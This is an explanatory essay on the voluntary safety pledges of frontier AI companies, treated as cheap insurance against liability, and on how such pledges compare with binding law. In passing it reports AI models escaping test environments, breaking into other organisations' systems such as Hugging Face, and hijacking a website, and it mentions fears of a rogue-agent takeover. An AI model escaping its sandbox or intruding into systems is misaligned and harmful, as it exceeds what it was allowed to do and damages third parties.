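# AI safety pledges as cheap insurance against liability, and how they compare with binding obligations

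## What have AI companies promised, and who can enforce it?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier developers) have publicly promised to test models before release, guard them against theft, publish plans for handling severe risks and, as of September 2026, bring in outside auditors. These promises are voluntary commitments, or pledges, and no court or regulator can enforce them as such. One economic criticism is that a pledge works like cheap insurance. It costs the company little and may soften the lawsuits, penalties and new laws that would otherwise follow an accident, while the company carries on much as before. How fair this criticism is depends largely on what the companies promised and on legal and economic ideas about who pays when something goes wrong.

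### Who pays for an accident

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on others and that the actor does not pay. For example, Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems. Whatever those organisations spent on investigation and repair is an externality unless Anthropic covers it. A company that does not pay for its accidents has too little reason to spend money preventing them.

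Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. OpenAI faces a class action in California over an incident in which its AI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the plaintiffs win, OpenAI will bear losses that now fall on other people. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plaintiffs rely on the state's computer fraud statute and argue that the system's autonomy does not excuse OpenAI.

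The law often makes an actor liable for harm only if it took less than reasonable care, a rule called negligence. Under this rule, a developer whose model escaped from a test would owe damages if it had never checked the test machines for an internet connection, but not if it had taken every sensible precaution. Under strict liability, it would owe the same damages in either case. Negligence therefore depends on the standard of care, which is the level of precaution a court treats as reasonable. For instance, a court might decide that a reasonable developer has outsiders test a model's hacking ability before release, in which case a developer that skipped the test would have fallen short of the standard.

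For frontier AI, that measure is still mostly guesswork. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share offering. Duball reports that the company cited the lack of clarity about which laws apply to harm from chatbots.

A binding obligation is a duty backed by law, with damages, fines or a sales ban for breach. If a statute requires an outside audit every year and a company skips one, the regulator can fine the company or take its product off the market. If the company had only promised the audit, it would face bad press and perhaps official disapproval. No one can enforce a pledge as such, but a broken one can still be used in court as evidence that a company was careless or misled its customers. The claim then rests on some other law, and the promise is only part of the proof. Unlike with a statute, the company usually has a say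 in the wording of a pledge and can often revise it later without asking anyone.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

On July 21, 2023 the Biden administration brought seven companies to Washington: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The official fact sheet, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), contains eight promises. The companies would:

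- test their systems for security risks before release, partly through independent experts;
- share information on managing risks with each other, governments and researchers;
- invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that anyone needs in order to run a model;
- make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop watermarks or other means of marking AI-generated content;
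- report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, and on appropriate uses;
- give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

An outsider could check some of these promises, at least in principle, such as whether independent experts tested a model before its release. Others are too vague to check easily. The promise to invest in cybersecurity doesn't specify an amount, and the promise to build AI that helps cure diseases is close to a description of the companies' business plans. A larger gap, which GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out, concerns the decision to release a model at all. The companies agreed to release weights "only when intended" but didn't say how they would decide. At the time, Meta let anyone download and modify some of its most advanced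 models for free, while most of the other companies kept theirs closed, so a shared rule would have forced at least one company to change its practice.

The fact sheet includes no penalty. In it, the administration promised to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities" and said it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. Eight more companies made the same eight promises that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. This time the White House described the commitments as an "important bridge to government action". Officials were therefore fairly open about seeing the pledges as a stopgap until laws were in place.

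The next large pledge came out of an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, where a more varied group of sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* lists OpenAI and xAI alongside Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi and Zhipu.ai from China. The number of signatories later rose to twenty, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

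*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added a requirement that each company publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to show how the company was meeting its commitments. Anyone can check whether a company published a document by a given date. (The record of kept and broken pledges covers whether the companies did so and whether the documents were any good.) The signatories also promised internal and external red-teaming, which means having people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

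The commitments on substance are looser. Companies pledged to assess the risks of their models across the whole life of a system, including, "as appropriate, before and during training". *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) examines this wording. The phrase "as appropriate" lets each company judge when an assessment is needed. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the change in public. That is sensible in a young field, but it also means that a company can weaken its safety framework and still comply with the letter of the pledge, so long as it publishes its reasons. As in 2023, the signatories accepted no penalty for falling short, and the text describes the commitments as voluntary.

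### The calls to slow down

By September 2026, several developers had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about the danger to humanity, and members of Congress were pressing for action weeks before the midterm elections. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that developers needed to slow the development of their most advanced models. The dangers he described included a takeover of the internet by rogue AI agents, possibly within six months.

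Other AI executives agreed within hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but said the details needed work. These were opinions posted on social media by people who run competing companies. None of the three executives named a speed, a date or a model that their company would hold back.

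The one firm promise was to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, access badges and company laptops, so that they could watch safety practices from the inside. Amodei proposed this for frontier developers. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic committed to it immediately, without waiting for other companies, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

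Amodei called for democratic governments to help AI companies coordinate on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and then for agreements with authoritarian states. The easiest agreement would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that can build improved versions of themselves would be hardest. He also said the democracies could slow down alone by no more than the lead that US companies held over Chinese ones. These conditions make the slowdown hard to treat as a pledge, because a company that never slows down can consistently say that they have not been met.

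David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own. He wrote that if they did not, the whole thing would look like "another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in their own favour. Berkowitz suggests instead that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Neither reading rules out sincerity, and the statements alone are not enough to tell which is right, since a sincere company and one buying time could both have posted them.

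### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Seventeen days later, on September 29, President Trump hosted the heads of the leading companies and signed a one-page text with six of them. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the first White House pledge in 2023, did not sign.

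The text goes by two names. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*, the document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and commentators at the Cato Institute and elsewhere use that title. Both names refer to the same document, with the same date, signatories and four main provisions, and "the Accord" is the shorter name for it.

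It opens from the premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Four layers of control follow, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes almost in full:

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
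2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and see that the company acts on them.

Banks and other large companies use a similar design, in which one group runs the controls, another checks them, and auditors and directors oversee both. The clause on hacking bears most directly on AI developers, since three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents of that kind.

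The weakness is in the phrase "operating as intended", because the company decides what is intended. An auditor could truthfully give a feeble control a good report if it worked as designed. The four layers set no limit on a model's risk and do not require a company to hold back a model that fails. The reports go to the company's own directors. Even the vague 2023 pledge called for outside testing before release. As written, the four layers also omit two parts of Amodei's September 12 proposal, which were desks and badges for evaluators and a slower pace of development.

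The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. Mascellino reports that they accepted it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and that they committed to the measures regardless.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that safety advocates replied that this is not the same as enforceable, and that the text states no consequences for a company that ignores it. The text also doesn't name any auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). Asked about bad actors, Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could step in. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims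 by businesses and so is the agency most likely to take an interest in a broken public promise. Some binding rules on AI exist, for example in California, but they apply to companies whether or not they signed the Accord.

The original text also had no dates, but the companies agreed on some on December 3, when they met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the list, which corresponds to the four layers as follows.

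| Layer of the Accord | Step that each company agreed to | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | December 31, 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in force | January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Set up the team | December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire an auditor | December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to meet and review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

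Dates make a pledge easier to check, and early in 2027 it should be possible to say which companies have an auditor. Stan notes, however, that the audits have no completion deadline and that the pledges remain voluntary. The minimum standards are "internal", so six companies could meet the January deadline with six different standards. The board committees need only "aim" to meet. Under the White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". On its face, this is broader than the old wording, which was about checking that controls work as designed. The auditors' actual role will depend on contracts that the companies have yet to sign or publish.

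Early outside reactions were divided. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, written for the Brookings Institution, Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center went further in remarks that Duball reports. He argued that the American public bears the costs of developers' unsafe decisions, which is an externality, and that only robust liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would therefore reduce the danger. At the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed a path towards self-regulation as a positive step in many ways, but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

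The people closest to the deal disagreed about whether more should follow. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it a start. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Sacks treated the job as done and credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

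## Why would an economist call a safety pledge cheap insurance?

For each company that signed the Accord, the costs were modest: salaries for a safety team, fees for an auditor and some of the directors' time. Most of the benefits would come only if something went wrong, such as an accident or a push for strict laws. Insurance works the same way, since a small regular payment limits a large, uncertain loss.

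"Cheap insurance" is a label for several claims that different people have made, many of them about other industries. No economist writing about AI seems to have made the whole argument under that name. Minor and Morgan (2011), in *CSR as Reputation Insurance*, described spending on corporate social responsibility (CSR, meaning what companies do for society beyond their legal duties) as an insurance premium, which is a pure cost in normal times and brings a benefit after an accident. More recently, in September 2026, EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* suggested that the slowdown AI executives were calling for could put off strict laws. The worry that protection makes companies careless comes mainly from research on product recalls and oil spills.

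### The premium and the payouts

A pledge can benefit a company in three ways. After an accident, prosecutors, regulators and juries may go easier on a company that looks careful but unlucky. Lawmakers may decide that a strict law is unnecessary or can wait. And the company may build up goodwill, so fewer customers and investors leave when they hear about an accident.

On this view, a company gains from a pledge when

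c < p·ΔL + Δq·K

where:

- c is the yearly cost of the pledge, including staff, reports and audits;
- p is the chance of a serious accident in a given year;
- ΔL is the amount that the pledge takes off the company's own loss if the accident happens, through lighter penalties and through goodwill;
- Δq is the amount by which the pledge lowers the chance of a strict law;
- K is what that law would cost the company.

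The right-hand side is the average yearly payout. A company that particularly feared a ruinous loss would pay more than that, as most people do when they insure a house.

Either payout could also be negative, because a plaintiff might quote the pledge in court or a legislature might copy it into a statute. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that industry practices that began as pledges can become the basis of negligence suits. A critic who calls a pledge cheap insurance is therefore making the empirical claim that the payouts are positive and larger than the cost. The criticism also depends on the company being no safer for having made the pledge, which the formula doesn't include.

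### An invented developer

The figures in this example are invented, and serve only to show how the parts of the argument fit together.

Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance each year of an accident that would do $30 billion of harm. Safeguards costing $200 million a year would cut the chance to 1%. On average, they would prevent $300 million of harm a year (1% of $30 billion). Society would gain $100 million a year, and a developer that had to pay for all the harm would buy the safeguards.

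This developer expects to pay only $5 billion. Perhaps some victims could never prove what caused their losses, or perhaps the company would go bankrupt before it had paid everyone. Economists call a company that could go bankrupt this way judgment-proof, because it cannot pay the full damages it could owe. A proposal in Lawfare lists being judgment-proof as one of three main reasons why frontier developers spend too little on safety, alongside the race between them and the difficulty regulators have in keeping up. With $5 billion at stake, the safeguards would save the developer $50 million a year but cost it $200 million, so it does not buy them.

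The developer then considers a pledge that costs $20 million a year. The pledge would take $500 million off its bill after an accident, which is worth $10 million a year at a 2% risk. It would also make a law that would cost the company $1 billion five percentage points less likely, which is worth another $50 million.

| Invented yearly figures | Safeguards | Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the developer | $200m | $20m |
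| Gain to the developer | $50m | $60m |
| Harm prevented, on average | $300m | None, if conduct stays the same |
| Does the developer buy? | No | Yes |

Once the developer has made the pledge, it expects to pay $4.5 billion after an accident, so the safeguards would save it only $45 million a year. It has slightly less reason to take care because other people now bear more of the loss, which economists call moral hazard. In ordinary insurance, an insurer would cover the $500 million, and would probably have raised the premium or required some precautions first. Here the victims or taxpayers bear that loss without setting any terms.

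The moral hazard in this example is small, though. The developer had already turned down the safeguards when they were worth $50 million to it, so the drop to $45 million doesn't change its decision. The drop would matter only for a safeguard priced between those two figures. The larger problem, that the developer pays for a sixth of the harm it might do, existed before the pledge. A critic who blames the pledge itself for carelessness has a weak case unless the pledge also prevents a law that would have required the safeguards.

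Lowering the chance of the law accounts for $50 million of the pledge's $60 million payout. Without that effect, the pledge would bring in $10 million and cost $20 million, so the developer wouldn't make it. With it, the pledge breaks even once it lowers the chance of the law by one percentage point. Even a pledge that backfired in court could be worth making. If it added $1 billion to the bill for an accident, the developer would lose $20 million a year in expected liability, still gain $50 million from the lower chance of the law, and come out ahead after paying for the pledge. Its incentive to buy safeguards would then grow a little, to $60 million. These proportions depend on the invented figures, but there is a general reason to expect similar ones. A serious accident is unlikely in any one year, so even a large saving on the bill shrinks when multiplied by p.

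The most doubtful assumption is that the pledge does not improve safety. If an accident would cause $30 billion of harm, and ignoring any laws the pledge prevents, it would repay its $20 million cost to society by cutting the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to about 1.93%. An auditor who found one serious flaw might reduce the risk that much. A pledge that is cheap insurance for the company can therefore also be good value for everyone else.

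### Does a good name soften the blow?

Researchers have looked for these payouts in other industries for about twenty years. Godfrey (2005), in *The Relationship between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth*, proposed that a company builds up "moral capital" through good works, a reserve of goodwill it can draw on when something goes wrong. People who think well of a company are more willing to believe it meant no harm.

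Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009), in *The relationship between corporate social responsibility and shareholder value*, tested whether social responsibility protects a company's share price from bad news. They used an event study, in which researchers predict how a company's shares would have moved without the news, given the rest of the market, and attribute the difference to the news. The study covered 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. Companies that had been active on behalf of society at large had some protection, but those whose efforts went towards their trading partners had none. A public promise about the dangers of AI looks more like the first kind of activity.

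Share prices reflect what investors expect, which might include fines, lost sales or new regulation. Hong, Kubik and colleagues (2019), in *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility*, looked directly at penalties. They collected 131 US cases against American companies for bribing foreign officials. Companies and prosecutors negotiate settlements in nearly all such cases, so prosecutors have a good deal of discretion. For each case, the researchers compared the penalty with the revenue from the bribe, and then with the company's social responsibility score from KLD, a ratings firm. A company whose score was one standard deviation higher, measured among companies in the same industry and year, paid about 30% less, or $6.6 million less on an average penalty of $22 million.

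Responsible companies might have received smaller penalties because their bribes were less outrageous. To deal with this, Hong and colleagues used the volume of law in the state where each company had its headquarters, adjusted for the state's population. Companies in states with more law tend to have better responsibility scores, but the amount of state law should have little effect on how a subsidiary in, say, China behaves. Using only the differences in scores that the volume of law could predict, they estimated that one extra point reduced the penalty by 65%, or $14.3 million.

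That headline figure is probably too high. It comes from a regression on logarithms, where a coefficient of −0.65 means a fall of about 48%, and a second version of the regression implies roughly 36%. Even the lower figure is a large discount for a good reputation. An earlier version, *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong and Liskovich, 2015), put the saving at $2 million and found that a company's score was unrelated to its cooperation or the features of its bribe. Hong and Liskovich concluded that prosecutors were showing a halo effect, the habit of assuming that someone good in one respect is good in others.

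This is fairly good evidence that ΔL can be positive. The companies had broken a criminal law, their charitable giving and pension plans had little to do with the offence, and they still seem to have paid less. It is weaker evidence of how large the discount would be after an AI accident. The average penalty in these cases was $22 million, and prosecutors might be much less forgiving of a widely reported disaster that cost billions.

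### When the policy doesn't pay

Bribery has little to do with most of what earns a company a good score. Research on product recalls is closer to the case of a frontier developer that caused an accident, because the developer would have failed at what it had promised to do well.

Minor and Morgan describe investors and regulators as using a company's past behaviour to judge whether an accident was caused by bad luck or bad management. They studied 184 recalls by large American companies between 1991 and 2006, again using KLD's ratings. These ratings record good and harmful conduct separately, so a company could have a record of either, both or neither.

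| Company's record before the recall | Number of recalls | Average effect on share value |
|---|---|---|
| Good works, no harm | 19 | +1.1% |
| No notable good works, no harm | 55 | −0.5% |
| Harm, no notable good works | 83 | −0.9% |
| Good works and harm | 27 | −2.5% |

Companies that did harm and tried to make up for it with good works fared worst. They lost 2.5% of their value, or $500 million for a company worth $20 billion. A company of the same size that did harm and did not try to make up for it lost a little under $200 million. Minor and Morgan concluded that investors saw the good works as a fig leaf.

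The numbers are too noisy to support firm conclusions. Results for the 27 recalls in the last row varied widely, with a standard deviation of nine percentage points. The gap between the last two rows is 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.8 (calculated from the spreads that Minor and Morgan report), so it could easily be due to chance. The difference between the top and bottom rows is better supported, but still borderline.

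The paper's case study of two makers of medical stents (small tubes that hold arteries open) supports the same conclusion. When Boston Scientific recalled a stent in 1998, its shares rose 5.5% more than would be expected from the market's movement, apparently because investors thought it was being vigilant. By the time of a 2004 recall, its rating for good works had stayed the same but its record on harm had become much worse, and its shares fell 18.9%. Two recalls by one company prove little, but they fit the paper's explanation that good works are easy to copy and publicise. A careless manager can give to charity as readily as a careful one, but checking every supplier year after year is harder to fake.

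Minor (2015), in *The Value of Corporate Citizenship*, took this further with a mathematical model and data on product recalls from 1991 to 2012. In the model, general good works create goodwill that makes an accident less costly, so managers put less effort into preventing accidents, which become more frequent. By contrast, work that directly addresses the risk makes managers' effort more productive, so accidents become rarer, and outsiders who know this are slower to suspect negligence.

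The data partly supported this. Companies with a strong rating for their products, which covers things like quality control and honest marketing, had fewer recalls. After a recall, they kept 2.5% to 3.2% more of their share value than companies with a poor product rating, a difference of about $1 billion for the average company in the study. Companies with a strong rating for community work, such as charity and volunteering, had more recalls, and the rating gave them no protection. Minor argues that some of the good works were insincere, and that outsiders punish a company when investigators discover this after an accident.

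Minor also estimated the value of this protection. With a 0.9% chance of a recall in any year, a $1 billion saving is worth about $9 million a year, which is a real-world estimate of p·ΔL. The drug company Merck reported spending $9.8 million on social responsibility in 2010. The $9 million is close to the $10 million in the invented example, so that developer would still have needed the threat of legislation to justify its $20 million pledge.

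These results conflict with those of Godfrey and colleagues, who found that activity for society at large protected companies, while dealings with trading partners did not. The findings may differ partly because Godfrey and colleagues studied many kinds of lawsuits and regulatory actions, while Minor studied faulty products. *Corporate Social Responsibility as Insurance* (2024) predicts that a reputation for responsibility protects a company from ordinary failures, but perhaps not from failures of responsibility itself, which would help reconcile the results. If that is right, a safety pledge gives a company little protection after a safety accident, though it might still help the company in a copyright dispute.

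The protection may also run out. HEC Paris, a business school, cites Shiu and Yang (2017) as showing that the effect quickly disappears after a further bad event, and advises managers that they can appeal to their good works only once in a crisis. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and, as EconoTimes notes, hijacked a public website. OpenAI had probably used some of whatever benefit of the doubt it had earned by the time of the Accord.

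### Do protected companies become careless?

Oil companies offer the clearest evidence, because US law requires them to report their spills and tax rules make their foundations' donations public. *Winning us with trifles* (Luo, Kaul and Seo, 2018) found that donations gave American oil companies insurance-like benefits, and that companies which gave more went on to spill more. According to the Carlson School of Management's *Carlson Faculty Show The Dark Side of Corporate Philanthropy Reputation Insurance*, each $100,000 of donations was associated with between $160,000 and $1.9 million of damage from further spills the next year.

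Big companies may both give more and spill more, so the correlation alone would be weak evidence. But the correlation was stronger for spills that a company could have prevented, and in states where local people were less able to hold it to account. Company size doesn't obviously explain either pattern, and both make sense if companies were relying on their reputations.

Luo and colleagues give two explanations, and their results fit a mixture of both. One is moral hazard, in which a company takes less care because its reputation protects it. The other is adverse selection, in which the people most eager to buy insurance are those who expect to need it. For example, an oil company that knows its pipelines are in poor condition has more reason than its rivals to start giving money away. If AI safety pledges cause moral hazard, developers would be more careful without them. If the problem is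 adverse selection, banning pledges would make nobody safer, but an eager signatory might deserve a closer look.

Companies can also get this kind of protection after the first disaster. In *Hacking Global Reputations*, Akey, Lewellen and Liskovich found that companies invest more in social responsibility after their reputation is damaged, and that this investment partly protects them from such damage. The pledges of September 2026 came soon after the disclosures of break-ins, which fits this pattern. The timing is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the break-ins alarmed the people in charge.

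None of this research is about pledges themselves. A donation costs money, whereas a company can sign a pledge for almost nothing, though carrying it out costs more. A developer that hires a demanding auditor and fixes whatever the auditor finds resembles Minor's companies with good quality control, which had fewer accidents and lost less when one happened. A developer that signs and carries on as before is closer to the oil companies. On the whole, the studies support the idea that reputation can work as insurance, and that general good works sometimes go with more accidents. They give less support to the idea that this insurance is cheap, because in the recall studies it mainly protected companies that had taken some trouble to avoid harm.

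### Do the executives have to be insincere?

Much of the public argument about AI pledges concerns motives. EconoTimes listed several ways a slowdown might benefit the leading developers. It could delay strict legislation such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. A slowdown would also give the leading developers time to earn back some of the enormous sums they had spent. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption, which would let rivals coordinate, "a ruse".

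Delaying laws and burdening rivals are different aims, and to some extent they conflict. A pledge binds only the companies that sign it, so it does little to raise costs for DeepSeek or a new start-up. To do that, the leading companies would need a binding law, preferably one whose fixed costs they could easily afford. In the formula, K might be negative for a law that hurt a company's rivals more than the company itself, and the company would want that law passed. The insurance argument assumes that the company wants to avoid the law, while Sacks's charge of regulatory capture assumes that it wants to write it. Both could be true of different laws, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

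Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, thinks that the heads of technology companies are too competitive to form a cartel, and that Zuckerberg in particular wants no part of one. The economist Tyler Cowen rejects the usual model of regulatory capture. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (2026), he argues that each leading executive sincerely believes the world would be better off if his own company won the race to very powerful AI. He writes that people should believe these executives when they say their motives are altruistic, even though "obvious selfish motives also happen to align with their plans".

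In the fullest reply to the cynics, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) points out that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Several people have also given up money to issue warnings. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

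Alexander's other main evidence is timing. In 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry, Amodei was already discussing the danger that superintelligent AI might destroy humanity. In a 2017 podcast, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he worried about an arms race between developers and hoped they could learn to cooperate. His proposal of September 2026 is recognisably the same idea, which he can hardly have invented to protect a company he had not yet founded. Alexander adds that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb" as business strategy.

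This convincingly answers the claim that executives made up the danger, but it doesn't answer the insurance argument, whose formula doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the risk to humanity. In the invented example, the pledge costs $20 million and brings in $60 million, so an honest chief executive and a cynical one would both sign.

Sincerity does affect the decision to spend on safeguards. The developer expects to pay $5 billion of the $30 billion of harm, leaving $25 billion to other people. An executive who cared about those people might count part of their losses as a cost. But to justify spending $200 million on safeguards that save the company $50 million, the executive would have to count at least 60 cents of every dollar that outsiders lost. The executive would then have to keep defending the decision to shareholders while competitors spent their money on better models.

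Amodei's concern about safety was evidently real, but it often failed to change what OpenAI did. Alexander recounts that in 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise the company on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested a coalition of AI developers that might head off an arms race. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Alexander describes years of conflict between a faction that put safety first and one that put the business first, and says the business faction usually won.

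If Cowen is right, each executive sincerely believes that the world would be safest if his own company won. A law that slowed the company down would then seem to him to endanger everyone as well as reduce profits. He would want to avoid it more than a purely selfish executive would, and would have more reason to sign a pledge that might prevent it.

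## Do pledges lower a company's legal exposure or raise it?

The insurance argument assumes that an accident costs a company less if it has made a pledge. Under US law, a pledge can also make the accident cost more. The effect depends largely on how the company worded the pledge, whether it kept it, and whether the people suing are accident victims, customers or shareholders. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle who pays for the damage a rogue AI agent does, or how careful its developer has to be. Most of the useful cases therefore come from older businesses such as tugboats, coal mines and fire alarms.

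### A kept promise as evidence of care

To decide whether a company took reasonable care, a court often looks at what similar companies do. Wildeford explains how a pledge can become relevant to that decision. Companies start addressing a known risk, experts come to agree that the practice is sensible, and it becomes common, though not necessarily universal. A company that followed the practice can then cite it in its defence, and a plaintiff can cite it against a company that didn't.

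In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a shattered glass shower door badly cut a tenant. Landlords commonly fitted safety glass in bathrooms by then, but this one had not. New York's highest court held that a jury could treat that failure as evidence of negligence, but not as conclusive proof, and that the jury still had to find the custom reasonable.

Companies usually help write the safety pledges they sign, so they might agree on a weak standard and then defend themselves by arguing that they did what the others did. The main obstacle to this defense is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals case about two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in 1928. A gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, and other tugs that heard the forecast had taken shelter. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand found the owners liable anyway, because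 a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". It mattered that a radio was cheap and that the danger was obvious.

Checking that a test machine is really disconnected from the internet is also cheap. A developer that skipped the check could hardly defend itself by showing that its rivals skipped it too. The rule gives less protection against a low standard when a safeguard is expensive or experimental, such as a new way of monitoring what a model is planning. Neither side could easily show what the safeguard would have achieved, so the jury might have little evidence to consider except what other developers did. The companies can therefore probably lower the standard of care somewhat by agreeing on weak practices, but only for precautions whose value is debatable.

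Evidence of care helps a defendant only if liability depends on how careful it was. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two proposals in Congress that would treat a pledge very differently. Under a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a developer would be liable if it had not put reasonable limits on its models' hacking abilities, so a defendant could try to show that its limits matched the industry's best. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would impose strict liability, so even a perfectly kept pledge would reduce the compensation owed only by preventing accidents.

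Criminal law offers the most explicit discount. Under the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, a convicted company starts with a culpability score of five points, which falls by three if it had an effective compliance programme at the time of the offence. With no other adjustments, this lowers the recommended fine by 60%, from between 1 and 2 times a base amount to between 0.4 and 0.8 times. The Accord's internal team, outside auditor and board committee make up much of such a programme. A company would have a fair claim to the discount if it carried out the Accord properly, rather than only on paper, and did not unreasonably delay reporting the offence.

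A developer may never need a pledge to reduce its penalty, though, because it may not face one to begin with. As Stanciuc notes, the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acted on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible.

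### Safe harbours

A jury can always decide that a company's precautions were inadequate. A safe harbour is a legal rule that lessens that uncertainty by reducing or removing liability for anyone who meets set conditions. Ohio has had one for data breaches since 2018. A business whose security programme follows a recognised standard has a defence if customers sue it for failing to protect their data.

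Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI, proposed a more ambitious version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It would work as follows:

1. A legislature sets up a government body to license private regulators that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. Each private regulator publishes safety and security standards. AI developers can choose to join, and the regulator audits those that do every year.
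3. A developer that passes receives immunity from tort claims (private suits for damages) over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. The developer loses the immunity if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the regulator withdraws its certificate.
5. The government body reviews the private regulators and can revoke the licence of one that overlooks violations.

Ball's scheme is voluntary, but it differs from a pledge because someone other than the company writes the standard, checks compliance and can take the benefit away. Developers might shop around for the most lenient regulator, and the scheme's success would then depend on whether the government was willing to revoke a licence.

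Legislators have tried several versions of the same exchange.

| Law or bill | What the developer must do | What it receives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (2025) | Obtain certification from a private body chosen by the state | Protection in suits over injury and property damage | Did not pass in 2025 |
| Federal RISE Act (2025) | Publish technical documentation for the model and keep it up to date | Immunity for errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use the model | Introduced in the Senate in June 2025 and sent to committee |
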